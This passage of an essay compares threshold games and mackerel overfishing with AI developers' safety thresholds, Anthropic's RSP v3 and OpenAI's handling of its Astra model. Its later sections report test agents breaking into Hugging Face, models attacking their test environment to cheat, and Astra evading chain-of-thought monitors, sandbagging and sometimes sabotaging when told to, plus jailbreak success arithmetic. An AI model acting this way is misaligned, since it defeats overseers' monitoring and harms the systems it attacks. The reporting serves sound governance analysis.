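| 150 exactly | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Players therefore cooperated fairly well when the threshold lay within about 3 percent of 150, and failed every time when the range was twice as wide. (The first and last rows match the earlier experiment in both design and results, so they are probably the same groups and not a replication.)

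In the case of the lake and the farms, a single council that does not know where the lake will tip can still charge each farm for its share of the risk. If ten councils share the lake, each gets the full benefit of its own farms but bears only a tenth of the expected harm, so none has enough reason to charge its farms for their full share of the risk.

### What a small game can show

The players were students who could lose €15. Ten people played together with the same money and the same costs, so 15 chips each was an obvious fair share. About half of the players who knew the threshold bought exactly that number. Governments and AI companies, by contrast, differ in wealth, in what they stand to gain and in what they believe about the danger.

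The workable range is also wider when more is at stake. The formula predicts that cooperation could have survived even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 if each player had stood to lose €95 instead of €15. The prospect of a catastrophe that would kill an AI company's own staff and customters might therefore restrain its leaders despite great uncertainty, if they believed it could happen and expected to be harmed themselves. But the players in the game knew the odds exactly. In a related experiment, groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds, which is closer to the situation AI developers face.

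Each group also played only once, whereas real competitors watch one another for years. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 40 groups of six play for ten rounds instead. Each player had $40, and if the group's payments fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of those groups received a warning that narrowed the range.

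Groups that knew the threshold paid in $119 on average, and groups that never learned more about it paid in $101. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no clear difference. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the average to $124 and reduced the chance of catastrophe, though not reliably. Late information can revive cooperation if it is precise enough. Hurlstone and his colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so vague warnings may help, though not enough.

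### Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

The United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland and the European Union share most of the north-east Atlantic's mackerel, and Russian boats fish for it too. Every autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) tells them, to the tonne, how much they can safely catch in total.

In *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024), ICES advised a catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes for 2025. Baird Maritime reported that governments agreed on a total in line with that advice but not on how to divide it. Several set themselves large quotas, and boats caught an estimated 755,000 tonnes, 31 percent more than advised. According to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*, catches had exceeded the advice by an average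 of 39 percent over 15 years.

The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025) shows that by September 2025 the mackerel spawning stock had fallen below Blim, the limit managers are supposed to keep it above. ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026. The EU proposed adopting that figure, but most members of the regional fisheries commission refused (WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*).

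In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total catch of 299,010 tonnes instead. Their agreement, in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, gives them 79.45 percent of that total. Their share is about 238,000 tonnes, over a third more than ICES had advised for all countries combined. They also asked ICES to assess the effects of catches 10, 20 or 30 percent above its advice every year. World Fishing reported that the EU fishing industry objected that the deal shut it out. By October 2026, NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) put the year's expected catch at around 400,000 tonnes, well over twice the advice.

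ICES then doubled its advised catch to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, after finding more fish than it expected. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), the chair of a Scottish industry group says the improvement "vindicates" the four governments' decision. I doubt that, because the governments did not have the new estimate when they set the 2026 total, and the new advice is still 11 percent below what boats were expected to catch that year. The Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity, says the stock has shrunk by 72 percent since 2016.

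The advised catch fell from 577,000 tonnes to 174,000 and then rose to 353,000 within three years, which gives any government that dislikes a number some reason to doubt it. In this respect the mackerel dispute resembles the games with an unknown threshold. But governments overfished even in 2025, when they had agreed on the total, because they disagreed over how to share it. They had no simple equal split like the 15 chips each in the games, and the fish had moved north-west since the 2000s, so Iceland and the Faroe Islands claimed more than older divisions allowed them.

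A government that cuts its fishing quota bears the whole cost but shares the recovery of the fish stock with everyone else. The remedy is to penalize overfishing. In June 2026 the EU, the UK and Iceland agreed to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than the agreed limit (Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026)). This resembles the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol on a smaller scale. It would be more credible if the UK and Iceland had followed the scientific advice themselves.

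### Exit clauses tied to rivals

AI companies anticipated this problem in their policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the two earliest versions.

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have justified loosening the restrictions.

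In 2024 Anthropic greatly broadened the clause. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and it did not need to have built the model yet. Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate in such a case. Williams and Freund point out that the clause, in a footnote, made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

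OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets tighter conditions for relaxing safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguard requirements, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

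Anthropic's current policy reverses the clause. The company now promises to maintain a lower level of protection regardless of what others do, and says when it would go higher.

| Clause | What sets it off | What the company may or must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards |
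| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has done so, and OpenAI has confirmed it | May lower its safeguards, publicly, but must stay above the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026: clear lead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every such rival can make that argument | Must match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
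| Anthropic, 2026: a better safeguard elsewhere | A rival reduces risk significantly more, at a cost Anthropic could match | Must make a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay |

### How the clauses could move standards

The 2024 and 2025 clauses could lower standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards let through one dangerous request in a hundred and a careless rival's let through fifty. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they let through forty and still be more protective than the rival. Its promise not to increase the overall risk would do little to prevent this, because attackers could already use the rival's model, and the worse the rival's safeguards, the easier that promise is to keep. The promise to stay more protective than the rival does stop developers from undercutting each other until no safeguards remain, but it lets the least careful developer determine the minimum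 standard for everyone else.

Anthropic's 2024 wording was also risky because it relied on a forecast. If two companies each expect the other to lower its safeguards, each can preemptively lower its own, and both forecasts then come true.

OpenAI could also accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without using its framework's exit clause. In routine judgements of whether safeguards are good enough, its safety group may consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and how well they are protected. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to those judgements. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards without announcing a change, so the lack of an announcement would be weak evidence that rivals have had no effect.

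Clauses that commit a company to match its rivals' safeguards could raise standards. If every developer promised to adopt any better safeguard that was practical for it, one company's invention would spread to all of them. Williams and Freund welcome this part of the policy for that reason. But it works best for safeguards that take little money or time, because competitors need not copy one that delays a company by months.

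Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful. The largest gap in its current commitments is that it makes no such promise for a close race in which one rival is careless, which is the case people worry about most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. The commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. They require evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack, and without it the company can seldom be sure that it leads its rivals or that they are all careful.

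Williams and Freund think the new arrangement is more honest than a promise to pause that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They also worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's promises now depend on what its competitors do, much as a country's mackerel quota depends on what other fishing countries do.

### What the laws require

A law can deter competitors where an unknown tipping point cannot, because it attaches a loss to a line that everyone can see. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from their results that when the threat of natural catastrophe is too uncertain to deter anyone, people have to impose a penalty themselves. Three sets of rules for AI might impose such a penalty.

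California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the state's compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its model weights. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

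New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This limit was vague, but it would have applied to competing developers alike. It was removed during negotiations with the governor.

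The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signing the voluntary Code of Practice is the simplest way to show that they do. All signatories must examine the same four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But each signatory defines its own tiers of risk and decides in advance which are acceptable. It must not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market.

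| | Who sets the capability threshold | Must a developer stop there? | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | The developer | Only if its own framework requires it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | The developer | Only if its own framework requires it | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code | The developer, for four shared dangers | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |

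None of the three sets a common capability threshold. All three use compute thresholds, and the EU's is lower than the American ones, but these determine which developers the rules cover and don't limit how dangerous a model may be. The EU comes closest to a shared limit because one regulator sees every signatory's tiers and could object if one signatory's were unusually lax. Over time, that might make the tiers more similar.

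The American laws penalize developers for breaking a promise but let them change it easily. A Californian developer that finds its threshold inconvenient can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is still better than a private decision, because rivals and reporters can see what happened. These rules may also lead companies to promise less.

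Some AI developers already separate their legal obligations from their voluntary promises. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for California's law and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The separation is reasonable, because a company that could be fined for missing its more ambitious goals might drop them. But it probably leaves those goals with little legal force.

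The size of the penalty matters too. In the poker-chip game, a player who held back at a known threshold saved 95 cents and lost €15. For the smallest developer subject to the main duties of California's law, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and delaying a leading model by a few months could easily cost more. The EU's largest fine for a company of that size would be about fifteen times as much. A Commission order to withdraw a model from Europe would cost the company far more than either fine, and it is the only one of these penalties that might outweigh a large commercial gain.

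Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should campaign harder for regulation.

### What would count as restraint

A developer that adds an inexpensive safeguard when its model reaches a threshold has followed its policy, but it has not shown that the threshold can restrain it under competition. Strong evidence would be a developer delaying a model that was ready to sell because a test showed it had crossed the threshold, even though a rival was about to release something similar and the delay lost the company money.

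Outsiders could tell that a threshold had delayed a model's release only with records showing when the company had planned to release it, when the test results came back, when the safeguards were ready and when the release took place. An independent tester would have to confirm the results, because companies also postpone models for ordinary reasons, such as bugs or a shortage of chips, and would rather attribute the delay to caution.

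Researchers could credit a *shared* threshold only if they also showed that the company would not have waited on its own. They could make a rough comparison because the laws cover some developers and not others. If covered developers began to delay risky models after a law took effect, while uncovered developers of similar models did not, the law would be a likely cause. Internal records would matter more than averages, because there are so few leading developers that one unusual company could determine the result.

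The comparison should also include rivals. When one company holds back, researchers could check whether the others release their models earlier, later or on schedule. Scientists who study mackerel fishing can answer that kind of question because they add up everyone's catch. Nobody yet keeps a comparable record of which AI models have reached which capability and what protections they had.

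## What AI companies did when their models reached the thresholds

In 2026, models from two leading developers reached or came close to thresholds the companies had set. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, before it had to apply the old version's most demanding safeguards. In August, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might have reached the company's highest level for cyberattack capability, and delayed the model while it strengthened its safeguards.

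### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits this promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed its commitments for more capable models.

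For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every developer would have to do to keep the risk low.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
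| Helping skilled teams make new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Being in a position to sabotage safety work | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Automating research | Research on security, keep full records of AI development, and publish risk reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own staff and the model itself |

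Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons but does not guarantee that it will meet the one for automated research. Its old policy would have required it to protect its strongest models from theft by state-backed hackers, but it now only recommends this.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of the company's released models and of any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. They also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

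Anthropic raised the threshold for automated research while its models were approaching the old one. Under the old threshold, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to set out the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

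The company had already begun publishing reports on the sabotage risk from its strongest models, so it was doing much of the work that the lower level would have required, although it no longer had to.

### Anthropic's reasons

The ambiguous test results were one reason for the change. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. It also doubted that any company could build the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

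Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a strict promise helps only if the people making it can predict what will be worth doing later. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could either gamble on solutions that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the deadline was far off.

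He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve much, because while the evidence of danger was ambiguous, people would think the company was raising a false alarm, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies, although it might be the right choice in some future situation.

Another argument for the change is that having to stop if a model reached a threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that one had. This is a weakness of a cap that a company applies to itself, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone else judge the model as to remove the requirement to stop.

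### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He objects that the new policy contains no test a model must pass before release. Anthropic has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also judges that argument, and he thinks a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself. He also fears that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause now that it no longer has to prepare for a pause.

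Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitments were binding. The right to revise is a weak defence, because a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one largely because it expected keeping it to become hard. Anthropic did at least announce the change openly, when it could have left the promise in place and quietly decided that each new model fell just short of the threshold.

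Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use its exit clause, which would give the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option.

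They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic would probably attract less attention by publishing a report in which it admits to high risk and defends the release. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

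### Definitions that kept changing

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it might pause even when no rule required it to, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. It also changed the definitions of two thresholds.

The threshold for automated research depended on what counts as doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic gives an example in which developers use three times as much computation each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily be enough to achieve this.

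Since July, a model has counted as reaching the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It has also counted if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level. For example, if a shortage of chips halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it again, the threshold would not be met, even though half of the progress depended on AI. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it gives little early warning unless the company forecasts the doubling correctly.

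The threshold for new weapons changed in May. It previously covered models that could "significantly help" skilled teams cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. It now covers models that can replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world, but the damage need only be comparable to that of Covid-19. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's models may significantly help the people this threshold concerns, but do not reach the new level.

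Anthropic says the new definition better matches the danger it is worried about. The change probably saved the company little work, since reaching the threshold would only have required it to extend its existing protections and advise policymakers. But if Anthropic says its models are below the threshold, readers now have to check which definition it used, as they do with the number of planetary boundaries crossed.

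### What the risk reports revealed

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was reassured by its own tests and by the fact that, since the model's release, there had been no public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

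Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. It said it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best existing one, but that it was not slowing development in general. Companies keep models internal for many reasons, so this alone does not show that a threshold led Anthropic to withhold this one.

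Anthropic had become less sure that the risk from automated research was low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Models now score so highly on the company's best tests that the tests no longer measure improvement. The Next Web reports that Claude writes most of the code Anthropic puts into production, and that the company says this has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

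Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers had left part of its system unprotected for eleven months without the company noticing. The classifiers were the main safeguard it had added in May 2025, when its models approached the threshold for known weapons.

The disclosure counts in favour of the new reports. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them, but he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. The reports would be worth more if outsiders regularly checked them. By August the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review.

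### How Anthropic's thresholds worked in practice

The threshold for known weapons worked much like a safe minimum standard in 2025, when Anthropic added safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. The threshold also seems to have changed what the company did. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. By his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Other staff then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners that sold access to the models to use the classifiers too. He is not a neutral source, but his account is specific, and he says he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

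The higher thresholds looked like hard caps, but Anthropic never had to apply them. It also did not invoke an exception like the one in a safe minimum standard, because it did not concede that a serious danger remained. It argued that stopping while others continued could be worse, but Karnofsky said he did not think the risk from existing models was high. Anthropic removed the limit before anyone had to decide whether the cost of respecting it was intolerable.

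Since February, most of the thresholds have mainly required Anthropic to weigh the risks and publish its reasoning when a model reaches them. The company still promises to keep its existing protections and to delay in some situations that depend on its rivals.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

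Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model's risk before and after safeguards. The framework would have required the company to stop developing a model that was still rated critical after safeguards, and to withhold one that was still rated above medium. The 2025 framework dropped the rating after safeguards. It requires safeguards during the development of a critical model, and OpenAI may release the model once the company judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

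To sell a critical model under its 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to claim that its safeguards lowered the model's rating two grades to medium, and outsiders could have challenged that rating. The 2025 rules allow a model to go on sale while still rated "Critical". Both versions of the rules could lead to the same decision if the safeguards work well.

### Harm below the threshold

In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model "Critical", AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only "High".

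Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its usual production safeguards for the test. The company later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. Its framework required safeguards before the release of a high-rated model but required them during development only for a critical one, so it did not require them when OpenAI was testing a high-rated model.

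This shows that the danger depends on how a company uses a model as well as on what the model can do, though it does not show that OpenAI set the critical level too high for released models. A developer that removes safeguards to measure a model's full abilities needs to contain it in other ways, even if the developer expects the model to fall below the threshold.

### From the finding to the release

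On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent. Like Anthropic in May 2025, OpenAI acted before it had proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

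Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

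By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra had reached the critical level, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks on known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

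OpenAI judged in the same announcement that its safeguards were good enough for release, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI says the two-week halt followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold may not have caused all of these delays.

| What OpenAI did | When | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the break-in | Break-in |
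| Halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the break-in | Break-in |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | From 7 August | Threshold |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities | At release | Threshold, at least in part |

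### What the threshold changed

The threshold most clearly affected OpenAI's internal use of Astra. The company already monitored tool use during the training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it extended this monitoring to all tool use by Astra. Detectors continuously examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they receive an alert about a serious security breach and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

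OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Nobody can say how much of this monitoring OpenAI would have done without the threshold, because the break-in had already given it a strong reason to monitor its models more closely.

The release came 27 days after the first announcement. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was a delay without knowing when OpenAI had planned to release Astra. The company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

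OpenAI also slowed down while competing with Anthropic, which had just said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than adding a safeguard that barely affected its business would be. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and not commit to a fixed delay.

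### How good the safeguards were

Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent. But a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, so an attacker would have to get past those too.

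OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking systems without being asked to. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which models could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had focused on this kind of behaviour when training Astra, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would act in situations the company did not anticipate.

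OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a more serious weakness in the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. These monitors are one of the main safeguards, and they became less reliable with Astra, the first model that needed them at the critical level. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides secret messages in its reasoning, and says that it breaks security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

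The evidence for the critical rating comes from OpenAI's own publications. Its benchmark results are for Astra with the access it planned to give people doing defensive security work, not for the version most customers would use. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of how well OpenAI protects the released version. In August, the company had said that government agencies and some AI safety organisations would also test the model's abilities.

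### A limit that OpenAI judged for itself

The critical level worked more like a safe minimum standard than a hard cap on capability. OpenAI treated doubt as a reason for restraint, stopped work that did not meet its requirements and resumed it when it judged the safeguards adequate. It then finished the model and released it, which a hard cap would have prevented. It did not justify the release by citing rivals' weaker protections, as its exit clause might have allowed.

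OpenAI still made every important decision itself. It published its case for the safeguards on 1 September and promised more detail at launch. The launch came two days later, so outsiders had almost no time to examine the full evidence before the public could use the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* said in August that the real test was whether the framework would hold under commercial pressure. OpenAI followed its procedure, but the short time before release makes it hard to tell how much commercial pressure affected its judgement.

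The company said in August that it would revise the framework again to cover safeguards in both training and release. It was already monitoring the training and testing of models that it rated only "High", which its rules did not require.
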